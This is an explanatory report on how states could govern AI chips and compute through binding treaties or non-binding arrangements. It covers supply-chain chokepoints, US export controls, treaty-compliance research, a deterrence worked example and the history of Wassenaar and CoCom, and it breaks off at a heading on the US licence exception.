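# International agreements on AI chips and compute: non-binding cooperation and binding obligations compared

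## The AI chip supply chain and the forms an agreement can take

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor specialised for training or running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Compute is the computing power available for that work, counted in either floating-point operations (FLOP) or chips. The most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, which makes the hardware an obvious place for governments to intervene. Chips are physical objects that can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and very few companies can make them, so they are easier to control than algorithms and data, which are easy to copy and can cross borders unnoticed.

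Those companies are based in several countries, so a government that wants to control AI chips usually needs other governments to cooperate. States have cooperated through unpublished understandings, public declarations, clauses in trade agreements and shared lists of sensitive goods. Researchers have also drafted full treaties. Only a few of these instruments create obligations under international law, but some of the non-binding ones have stopped shipments.

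### From design software to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in California and owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation software, and two leading vendors of that software, Cadence and Synopsys, are also American. MacroPolo, a think tank that studies the Chinese economy, counts these tools among the industry's chokepoints.

Nvidia leads in chip design but has real competitors, so a control aimed at Nvidia alone would miss a good deal of AI computing power. Between April and June 2026, Nvidia's chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped, and Google's made up 25.4%, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Epoch measures these totals in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by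 that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million. Nvidia's lead may shrink further. JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest puts its share of future computing deals with leading AI developers at 39%, down from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*.

Chip factories need lithography machines, which project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds EUV machines. According to MacroPolo, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build.

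Most of the advanced chipmaking machines are in the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures chips designed by other companies. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC held 75% of the entire contract chipmaking market, which includes chips for cars and household goods, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026). Samsung held 6% and China's SMIC 5%. TrendForce, another market research firm, put TSMC's share at 72.5% in the previous quarter, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reported. For advanced manufacturing alone, which AI chips need, Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90%. Nvidia's rivals also mostly depend on TSMC's factories.

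This step produces a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. For large AI models, the die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough. Three firms make HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, so shares within this group can change quickly, though no fourth firm appears in the table. The memory makers also depend on ASML for EUV machines. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, HBM was so scarce that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's machines.

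Advanced packaging then joins the logic die and the memory stacks in one unit. Frontier chips use a process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), and TSMC essentially controls the capacity for it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. TSMC expanded that capacity from roughly 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, according to the industry estimates that Epoch uses. TSMC fabricates a logic die about sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before.

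The chip then goes into a server, most likely in an American company's data centre. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### What the concentration makes possible

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, ask which agreements on AI hardware anyone could enforce. They argue that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from fabrication to its place in a data centre, because so few factories, packaging plants, memory makers and lithography suppliers exist. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Nobody could currently evade these controls by building a secret factory, since a plant capable of making frontier chips is too large and complicated to build covertly.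 Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and leave out the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that an agreement has to overcome. Chips that buyers already own are also much harder to track than new ones.

Each host country has something close to a veto. A chip needs every step of production, so where a firm has no substitute, the government with authority over it can stop the supply by forbidding sales. These vetoes differ in strength and speed. If the Netherlands blocked all EUV exports, nobody could buy a replacement elsewhere, but the machines already installed would keep working as long as someone serviced them. A halt at TSMC's factories would reduce shipments within about four months. South Korea has a strong but incomplete hold on memory, because its two memory makers held 83% of the HBM market in mid-2026 and Micron would have every reason to sell what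 it could to customers they stopped supplying. The possibility of such backfilling, in which a supplier in one country sells what another country's supplier may no longer sell, is the main reason a government with a strong position still wants partners.

The point in the supply chain where a control applies also determines which other industries it affects. Epoch found that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Most of the remaining logic wafers went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. A limit on memory or packaging would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, while a limit on advanced wafers would also restrict many products that an AI agreement isn't meant to cover, and their makers would complain to the host government.

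Researchers disagree about whether this calls for international agreements. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, argued that it does, because the supply chain spreads across so many countries and because a state that keeps chips from criminals at home gains little if they can buy them abroad. A paper from the Institute for Law & AI compared how much nine areas of AI policy gain from international treatment. It found strong benefits for the oversight of companies that rent out compute, and lower or mixed benefits for the distribution of chips. The two positions are closer than they look, because one state may manage a good deal of chip distribution alone if its law reaches far enough beyond its borders, and the United States has designed its export controls to reach far beyond its own.

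### How an export control works

An export control is a national law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology leave the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system.

It begins with a control list, which describes goods by their technical properties so that firms can tell whether their products are covered. For AI chips, the central measure is total processing performance, which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS's October 2023 rule covered any chip scoring 4,800 or more, along with some less powerful chips that have high performance for their area. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), more than three times the threshold.

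If the product is on the list and its destination requires a licence, the exporter applies for one. The application identifies the goods, the buyer and the intended use. BIS decides under its announced policy for that type of case, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. Much depends on the end user, who will actually have the goods, since the buyer may be a trading company acting for someone else. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence even for goods that others can buy freely.

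Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction and take away a firm's right to export. These penalties apply to exporters and their managers, and the rules do not bind other states.

Export controls traditionally apply to goods that cross a border, so they don't cover a Chinese company that rents time on chips in a Malaysian data centre. Nvidia attributes only 2.2% of its revenue to Chinese customers in its accounts. Weng Shu-ting, an analyst at the Taiwanese firm DIGITIMES, estimates that China accounted for 15 to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre business once smuggling, Chinese-built data centres abroad and remote rental are included, according to 聯合新聞網's news report *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33%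 Google急追* (2026). Nobody outside the trade can check her estimate, but even the low end is several times the official number. The same report describes a new BIS rule that adds licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil and requires data centres to declare who rents their compute. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the US House of Representatives has passed, would go further and restrict the renting itself, according to NDTV Profit.

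### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology and, in some versions, to goods containing parts produced that way. The rule can therefore restrict a Taiwanese company's sale of a chip to a buyer in China, even if the company makes and packages the chip in Taiwan.

Under the rule, a foreign manufacturer needs a US licence, as if it were shipping from the United States, when a good meets two tests. The production test covers goods that are the direct product of specified American software or technology, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The destination test covers goods going to a country or company that BIS has named. Practically every advanced factory uses American design software and some American machines, so almost all of them meet the production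 test, and whether they need a licence depends mainly on the destination.

In 2020, BIS extended the rule to chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives with factories in Asia, interpreted the rule's scope differently and kept selling to Huawei. In 2023, Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for shipping the company more than seven million drives without a licence.

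Washington can thus use the foreign direct product rule to control part of the chain without any other government's agreement. But the rule relies on firms having something to lose in the United States. It also lets one government regulate factories on another's territory, which allies resent. A partner that issues its own controls can enforce them with inspectors, customs officers and courts that BIS does not have. Negotiators often expect Washington to apply the rule if talks fail.

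### What makes an agreement binding

Governments that do negotiate have to decide whether their agreement will be binding. An agreement is binding if its parties intend it to create obligations under international law. Its title does not determine whether it is binding. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", and the convention's drafters understood this definition to include the intention to create obligations.

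Courts look at the text and the circumstances to decide whether governments intended to be bound, and can find that intention even where a government denies it. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later insisted that he had only recorded a political understanding. The International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the minutes were a binding agreement because they set out commitments that both governments had accepted. By contrast, the leaders of 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a long and detailed document on European security, with great ceremony in 1975, but it stated that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. The Act was not binding, and states that followed it did so by political choice.

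Binding and non-binding agreements differ in how a state can respond when another state breaks them. If the agreement is binding, the injured state can demand that the breach stop, claim reparation and respond with proportionate measures that would otherwise be unlawful. If it is non-binding, the injured state can only complain, withdraw cooperation or take other steps that were already lawful.

People who call an agreement strong or weak usually mean more than whether it is legally binding. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal separated three properties of agreements, which are obligation (legal force), precision (how exactly the rules define what parties must do) and delegation (how far the parties let a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, interpret and apply the rules). They define hard law as having a high degree of all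 three, and an agreement becomes softer as it loses any of them. Because the properties can vary separately, a non-binding list can specify a machine to the nanometre while a binding treaty leaves its obligations very vague.

Precise terms can also create loopholes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. Shortly afterwards, it became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use missiles that would enter an orbital path but come down before completing a circle, and so would never be "in orbit". The Institute for Law & AI uses the case to illustrate misspecification, in which a legal rule relies on a measurable proxy for what its drafters care about and fails when the proxy no longer tracks it. Agreements on compute run the same risk. A compute threshold, the amount of compute above which limits or reporting duties apply, is a proxy for dangerous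 capability, and it will become unreliable if developers learn to get the same capability from less compute.

Enforcement is a further, separate matter. It covers what happens to a party or firm that breaks a rule, and who may impose the consequences. Many treaties provide no penalty and no court, while a non-binding arrangement can lead to a prison sentence through national law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty states agree on lists of military and dual-use goods, creates no obligation under international law, but the United States writes entries from those lists into its own control list. An American exporter who knowingly ships such an item without a required licence commits a crime under the 2018 Act, with the same maximum of twenty years in prison. The arrangement does not require any government to adopt such a rule or keep it.

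### Four tests for either form

Whether a binding or non-binding agreement would govern this supply chain better depends on how each performs on enforcement, flexibility, verification and participation. Enforcement concerns governments as well as firms, since a state that quietly stops issuing penalties can undo an agreement without breaking any of its own laws. Flexibility is how easily parties can change the rules or leave, and it matters because chips perform better with each generation. The nuclear precedent is discouraging because it took so long, with Bernabei and colleagues counting seven years from the first American proposals for international control in 1946 to the speech that opened serious talks, three more to negotiate the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and another before it came into force. Verification means gathering and checking evidence on whether parties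 keep their commitments, and it may require access to factories and data centres that a state will grant only under certain terms. For participation, the number of states that join matters less than whether those with vetoes join and whether anyone able to backfill supply stays out.

An agreement could do well in all four respects while requiring almost nothing. A comparison therefore also has to consider depth, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

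## Why states choose binding or non-binding agreements

States face greater consequences for breaking a binding agreement than a non-binding one. But binding agreements take longer to conclude and are harder to change, and some governments can't get their legislatures to approve them. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for decades about when binding agreements are worth these drawbacks. Most of their examples come from trade, arms control and the environment, because agreements on AI chips are too recent to have much of a record.

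### The case for non-binding form

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, called informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation. Governments use them to avoid a visible national pledge, to get around ratification, to settle matters quickly and quietly, and to keep the freedom to change or drop the deal later. They use them for major matters too, as when the United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis with an informal agreement. Lipson's category is wider than non-binding arrangements, since it includes some executive agreements that bind states under international law, but the same reasons apply to non-binding arrangements.

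Ratification is the obstacle that most often stops an American president from making a treaty binding. Two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 opponents can block one. The Senate never approved SALT II, a 1979 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles and bombers. In 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviets did the same. President Reagan, who thought SALT II a bad agreement, confirmed this policy in 1982 and again in 1985. Some restraint therefore survived without ratification, but it was hard to know how much. Lipson notes that Reagan left it unclear which parts of the treaty the United States would observe, and that each government accused the other of violations.

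An informal agreement is also easier to keep secret. Members of the United Nations must register their treaties with it for publication, but officials can leave an informal understanding unpublished. That suits a government that is about to stop its own companies from selling to a large customer and doesn't want to name the customer. However, parties who write little down to preserve secrecy may disagree about what they promised. Lipson gives the example of American and Israeli intelligence agencies, which have had secret accords since 1951 and still spy on each other to some extent. Neither side can say exactly which spying is tolerated and which violates the accords.

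For chips, easy revision may matter more than secrecy because performance thresholds become outdated quickly. Officials can change a non-binding list at a meeting, whereas a treaty amendment often has to go through each party's ratification procedure again. Abbott and Snidal add that softer agreements help governments deal with uncertainty. A government that can't predict how much a rule will burden it may accept the rule on trial but not as a permanent duty. Softer agreements also intrude less on sovereignty and make it easier for states that want different things to compromise.

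States also choose informality for some less creditable reasons. Vabulas (2011) includes weaker enforcement among the things states want from informal intergovernmental organisations (regular groupings of states without a founding treaty). Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, connects the choice to domestic politics. Negotiators who face few domestic constraints may prefer an informal body because it preserves their freedom of action, and when governments disagree about how formal a body should be, the more powerful ones are more likely to get their way. An American administration that can already impose export controls without a vote in Congress has little reason to ask the Senate to approve a treaty on the same subject.

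Non-binding rules can become the basis for binding ones. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces parts of the European Union's binding AI Act to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019. But governments can also use the two forms against each other. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, argue that most scholars treat binding and non-binding instruments as alternatives or complements and overlook how often they conflict. A state that dislikes a binding rule can sponsor a non-binding text that contradicts it and then cite that text.

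### What binding form adds

The main argument for binding agreements is that they make commitments more credible. Suppose the Netherlands gives up sales of chipmaking machines because Japan has promised to do the same. The Dutch government needs reason to believe that Japan will keep its promise even after Japanese firms begin to complain. A treaty provides one, because a state that breaks a treaty damages its reputation with potential future partners. According to Ku and Diehl's summary in *International Law* (2009), Abbott and Snidal also hold that hard law makes commitments more credible than softer instruments do. The effect depends on the state having a reputation to lose, and Lipson points out that a state already known for breaking promises risks little by making another promise.

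Verdier's *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* describes a government that can't tell in advance whether its partner wants to cooperate or to exploit it. A partner that spends months negotiating and ratifying a treaty shows that it is serious, since a government planning to cheat would be less willing to make that effort. Informal agreements take less effort, so they don't provide this evidence.

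A binding agreement can also change a country's domestic law. In some states a ratified treaty becomes part of national law, and in others it obliges the legislature to pass a law implementing it. A statement by ministers usually does neither. Lipson observes that the 1981 announcement on SALT II did not necessarily bind Congress or the American courts. Agreements on AI depend heavily on domestic law because private companies design the chips and train the most powerful models. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, therefore expects a binding regime to require members to impose its rules on companies through national legislation.

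A binding agreement is more likely to survive a change of government because the obligation belongs to the state and so binds later governments. This protection is limited, and the United States has withdrawn from both kinds of agreement. It left the non-binding 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and a binding treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. The treaty required six months' notice, which gave other governments time to respond.

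Even in important agreements, states often do without treaty status, a court or inspectors. Guzman finds this puzzling because each would make their promises more believable. Governments probably expect to need some leeway themselves. A provision that punishes the other side's breach also punishes their own, even an accidental one, and the punishment may do little to compensate the state that suffered.

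Whether to make an agreement binding and what to commit to in it are separate choices, a distinction the legal scholar Kal Raustiala draws. Negotiators may give up some of one to get the other. A government that insists on a binding treaty may get it only by accepting weaker commitments, and the treaty would then change states' behavior less than a non-binding understanding between ministers.

### The dispute over compliance

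States keep most of their treaty commitments, although few treaties include serious penalties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the best-known defenders of what critics call the managerial school, concluded that penalties are mostly irrelevant. In their view, governments that break treaties usually do so because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the money or staff to carry it out, or because social or economic conditions have changed beyond their control, rather than on purpose. The remedies they favor are clearer rules, technical help, better dispute procedures, and more openness about each party's actions. Sanctions are costly, and in practice only major powers can impose them alone.

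In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance with treaties is high but reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. States choose which treaties to sign and avoid those they expect someone to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that most treaties are shallow. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom compare this to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less can keep its mistakes down by playing easier music, so a listener who only counts mistakes will conclude that rehearsals are useless.

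Both sides could comply with SALT II, for example, while more or less following their existing plans. The treaty cut the number of launchers and bombers, but it allowed so many extra warheads and cruise missiles that each side could increase its nuclear weapons by 50–70%.

Downs and colleagues used a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100% to show why deeper agreements need harsher punishment for cheating. Larger agreed tariff cuts increase the benefit of mutual compliance, but they increase the gain from cheating faster. In their example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% is stable if the victim of a breach withdraws cooperation for two periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by more than about 37% cannot last, even if the victim withdraws forever. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about each country's gains, but the same pattern holds wherever the gain from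 cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperation.

They also looked for violations that incapacity and ambiguity could not explain. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the fleets of the great powers between the world wars, the United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. The Japanese cruiser Atago exceeded its announced size by 20%. These excesses were too large to result from misreading the treaty. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as their commitments became deeper. Under the old tariff agreement, the accused state could veto sanctions, and they were used only once. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, approves retaliation automatically unless every member objects.

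This evidence doesn't settle the matter. Downs and colleagues concede that a few arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without providing for enforcement. But they argue that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have disarmed anyway, which is plausible but impossible to check. Their measure of depth has the same problem for every treaty, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without it. The managerial explanation also fits part of the chip trade quite well. A customs service with no one trained to trace servers will let smuggled chips through whatever its government intends, and training would help it more than a threat.

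Even if Downs and colleagues are right, their argument supports punishment rather than binding form itself. They suspect that the most effective enforcement is decentralised, and cite American laws that allowed the US government to punish other countries over fishing and wildlife. A non-binding understanding could therefore support deep cooperation if a member can cut off something the others need. *What's left out and why?* looks for hidden arrangements of this kind behind agreements that contain no formal punishment even though a statistical model predicts it. Coercion may also make states less willing to cooperate voluntarily. Scott and Stephan suggest this in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, drawing on studies of private contracts in which outside sanctions seemed to have that effect on people.

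### Evidence on treaty effects

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) carried out the broadest test of whether treaties work. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties quantitatively and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. Their paper, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reports that trade and finance treaties were the exception. Treaties on security, human rights, humanitarian crises, the environment and maritime affairs showed no measurable benefit overall.

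Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that, of four design features compared in treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were associated with better results. The other three were procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. This finding challenges the managerial school's strong emphasis on transparency. It is consistent with the view of Downs and colleagues, who argue that discovering a breach matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

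The finding on enforcement is a correlation. States that accept sanctions may be the ones that already meant to comply, which would make the sanctions look more effective than they are. For some treaties, there was also too little good research to show an effect either way. The studies cover only treaties among more than two countries, so they provide no direct evidence about a bilateral trade deal. They also do not compare treaties with non-binding arrangements, so they can't show that a declaration would have done worse.

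Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties had larger effects when researchers measured from the date of signature than from ratification or entry into force. They suggest that the contact and social pressure of negotiating may change behaviour more than the later legal steps. If so, a well-run negotiation that ends in a non-binding text might achieve much of the benefit of a binding treaty. But governments may also have begun to comply early because they expected the treaty to come into force, and the pooled data can't distinguish between these explanations.

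### Depth against participation

A demanding agreement tends to attract fewer members. If every negotiating state must consent, the least willing one sets the terms, and each added state may be less willing still. Consistent with this, Poirier and Hoffman found signs that treaties have smaller effects when the negotiating forum is larger, although they call the pattern only suggestive.

The choice is easier for chips than for carbon emissions because only a few governments can block the supply of chips, whereas every country emits carbon. But which states must join depends on what the agreement controls. An agreement to limit what developers do with chips they already own would have to include the states where those chips are, among them China and the United States.

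Baker considers a small group of states easier to assemble and thinks the speed of AI development favours starting with one. His main worry is legitimacy, since AI accidents and misuse could harm people in countries that had no part in writing the rules. He suggests opening the agreement to any state that accepts its terms. Chemical weapons agreements expanded in this way, when a 1990 accord between the United States and the Soviet Union led to a global convention. Members could attract others by sharing access to advanced AI systems, and could deny chips to states that stay out or break the rules.

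If a chip supplier gives members generous access to chips, more states will join the agreement, but the supplier will have less to withhold from a violator whose data centres are already full. Refusing chips to non-members keeps pressure on them to join, but also gives them a reason to fund a rival chip industry.

### The problem of inspecting without exposing secrets

Members of a deep agreement want proof that the others are complying. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, calls missing information about performance a frequent and major barrier to cooperation. Military rivals often can't accept the additional inspections that could provide this information.

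*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the inspections needed for arms control can themselves endanger a state. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that the state isn't secretly arming, but what they see may also show a rival where it is weak or which targets to attack. Sometimes the least inspection that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow. No agreement is then possible, even if both governments sincerely want to disarm and would save a great deal of money by doing so. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's dealings with inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

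How much an AI inspection reveals depends on the rule being checked. An inspector who counts chips in a building learns how much compute a country has and where it is, which is useful to military planners. An inspector who checks whether those chips are training a forbidden model might also see the developer's methods, its customers' data or a defence ministry's work. Better technical methods could reduce this exposure by confirming one fact and revealing little else. Making an agreement binding can give inspectors a right of entry, but it doesn't limit what they see, and a state that fears exposure will refuse to sign.

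Governments may settle for slow or incomplete inspections that uncover a violation only after a delay. The length of the delay affects how severe the penalty has to be.

### A worked example

Suppose two states agree to limit their AI chips and decide each year whether to keep the agreement. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3 a year. A state that secretly breaks it gets 5 a year until the other finds out. After that, neither limits its chips, and each gets 1 a year. The payoffs are in arbitrary units and represent everything a government cares about, including security and money.

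Governments value this year's benefits more than next year's. The discount factor, δ, measures how much. With δ = 0.7, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.7 now if it comes next year and 0.49 if it comes in two years. A low δ can reflect an impatient government or one that doubts the agreement will last.

Keeping the agreement forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). If the other state needs *k* years to discover a breach, cheating is worth 5 a year for *k* years and 1 a year after that. Restraint is the better choice when

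3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^*k*, which simplifies to δ^*k* ≥ 0.5.

If a violation is discovered after one year, restraint holds when δ, which measures how much a government cares about the future, is at least 0.5. If discovery takes three years, the government has to care much more about the future, with δ at least 0.79.

For two governments with δ = 0.7 and a three-year delay before cheating is discovered, keeping the agreement is worth 3/0.3 = 10. Cheating brings 5 + 3.5 + 2.45 = 10.95 before discovery and about 1.14 afterwards, for a total of 12.09, which is 2.09 more than keeping the agreement. A penalty could remove that gain, but it would come only in the fourth year, when each unit is worth 0.7³ = 0.343 today. The penalty would therefore have to be about 2.09/0.343 = 6.1, or roughly two years' benefit from the agreement.

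| Years before discovery | Lowest δ at which restraint holds | Penalty needed when δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 14.4 |

A binding agreement is useful here if it supplies the penalty. Most treaties impose no fine, so the penalty of 6.1 would have to come from lost reputation, lawful countermeasures, or the loss of other benefits that the parties tied to the agreement. If these add up to only 2 or 3, the agreement fails even though it is legally binding. A non-binding arrangement with good monitoring could cut the delay from three years to two, which would nearly remove the need for a penalty.

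The necessary penalty also rises with the depth of the agreement. Suppose a stricter limit raises the payoff from mutual restraint to 4 and the payoff from secret cheating to 9. With a two-year delay, the necessary penalty rises from 0.3 to about 7.3. Downs and colleagues used tariffs to make the same point.

The example treats discovery as certain and leaves out false alarms. Real evidence is often ambiguous, and a government that punishes on suspicion may destroy an agreement that the other side was keeping. The example also assumes the injured state will punish forever. Both states are worse off during the punishment, so they would be tempted to forgive and start again. A state that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from cheating.

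The assumption that payoffs return to 1 after discovery may be the least realistic for AI. Three years of secret training could give a state a lead that lasts after its rival responds, and the penalty would then have to be larger than 6.1. The example also has no third countries, and backfilling by one of them could make the punishment much milder.

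## The Wassenaar Arrangement and its shared control lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main forum for shared export control lists, began work in 1996 and has 42 participating states, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Russia has participated from the start. China and Taiwan, where TSMC is based, are not members.

### How the lists work

The members keep one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, a group of technical experts discusses changes, and the plenary, a meeting of all members normally held each December, adopts them by consensus. Any member can therefore block a new entry.

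Each government then puts the entries into its own law. The founding text, the Initial Elements (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Basic Documents*, 2015), commits members to control every item on the lists but makes the decision to allow or refuse an export "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members apply all measures "on the basis of national discretion". A government can thus require a licence for a listed machine and then grant every licence its companies request. In a footnote, Russia and Ukraine recorded that they regard the dual-use list as a reference list.

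The goods that worry members most are on a Sensitive List and a Very Sensitive List. A member that refuses a licence to export one of these goods to a non-member tells the other members within 60 days, but the others may still approve the same sale. Suppose Germany refuses to let a German firm sell a sensitive machine to a buyer outside the arrangement, and a year later Italy licenses an Italian firm to sell that buyer an equivalent one. Italy has to report the approval within 60 days, because the German refusal is less than three years old. The other members will know about the sale and may complain, but Italy has broken no rule. For goods that are only on the wider dual-use list, members report refusals as totals twice a year and don't have to report such an approval.

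These reports are confidential, so nobody outside the governments can say how often members undercut each other. The small secretariat in Vienna has no inspectors, and the Initial Elements contain no penalties.

### CoCom and the Toshiba affair

The arrangement's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), also had no founding treaty, but it restricted its members much more. The United States and its allies used it from 1949 to 1994 to keep strategic goods from communist countries. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union had to ask the others, and a single objection could block the sale. Under Wassenaar, a member can veto a new control but not another member's export.

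CoCom could not punish breaches itself. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Both companies misdescribed the equipment in their export papers. CoCom learned of the sale in 1985 from a man who had worked on it for a trading company, and Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

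Japan and Norway acted only in 1987, after the United States pressed them. Japan's trade ministry barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and a court later fined the company 2 million yen and gave two employees suspended prison sentences. Norway closed the Kongsberg subsidiary that had handled the sale. The US Congress thought these penalties too mild. In 1988 it imposed three-year bans on most imports from Toshiba Machine and the Kongsberg subsidiary, and on most US government contracts with their parent companies.

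National governments carried out all of this enforcement. This fits the suspicion of Downs and colleagues that decentralised punishment works best, although enforcement took about five years and depended on an informer and on Toshiba's need to keep its American market.

When the Cold War ended, CoCom's 17 members decided they no longer needed an alliance against the East. They dissolved it in March 1994 but kept using its lists nationally until they had a replacement. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the new arrangement in 1995, and members pledged in its founding text not to target any state or group of states. American negotiators wanted members to respect each other's refusals to license exports, but other arms exporters would not agree, which left the larger group with weaker commitments than CoCom's.

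### One item from agreement to law

In December 2021 the members agreed to control exports of software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side, which reduces leakage and lets manufacturers shrink circuits to 3 nanometres and below.

The talks were confidential, so it isn't publicly known which government proposed the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) describes part of the American preparations. US agencies identified the technology through a regular review, which drew on advice from companies, technical committees and other members.

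BIS published the American rule on 15 August 2022 but delayed the software control by 60 days, until 14 October, because it was unsure how to apply that control. Design software often serves several types of transistor, so BIS asked companies which features particularly suit gate-all-around circuits. It said the answers might also help with later American proposals to revise the entry.

The first European Union list update that could include the software came on 21 October 2022 and was published in the Official Journal on 11 January 2023, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). European exporters therefore probably came under the control about thirteen months after the agreement.

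The American rule took effect ten months after the agreement, but BIS usually takes a year or more to implement a Wassenaar decision, according to Rapa and Thomas of the law firm Blank Rome. In the meantime, companies may be able to keep selling items that 42 governments have already agreed to control.

### Deadlock after the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two months after joining the consensus on design software. Members continued to update the lists every year, but could no longer agree on several important additions. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes this to a Russian veto. In a September 2025 memorandum, the European Commission said that Russia's behaviour had limited the number of changes in 2024. Because the talks are confidential, outsiders cannot check which entries Russia blocked or what reasons it gave.

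In 2025, members still agreed to update entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, and to remove some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new control on advanced chips.

Several governments then adopted chip controls on their own. Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain had announced national controls on advanced technology by September 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls Including for Quantum Chips* (2024). The United States, the Netherlands and Japan also reached their 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines outside the arrangement.

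### The American licence exception

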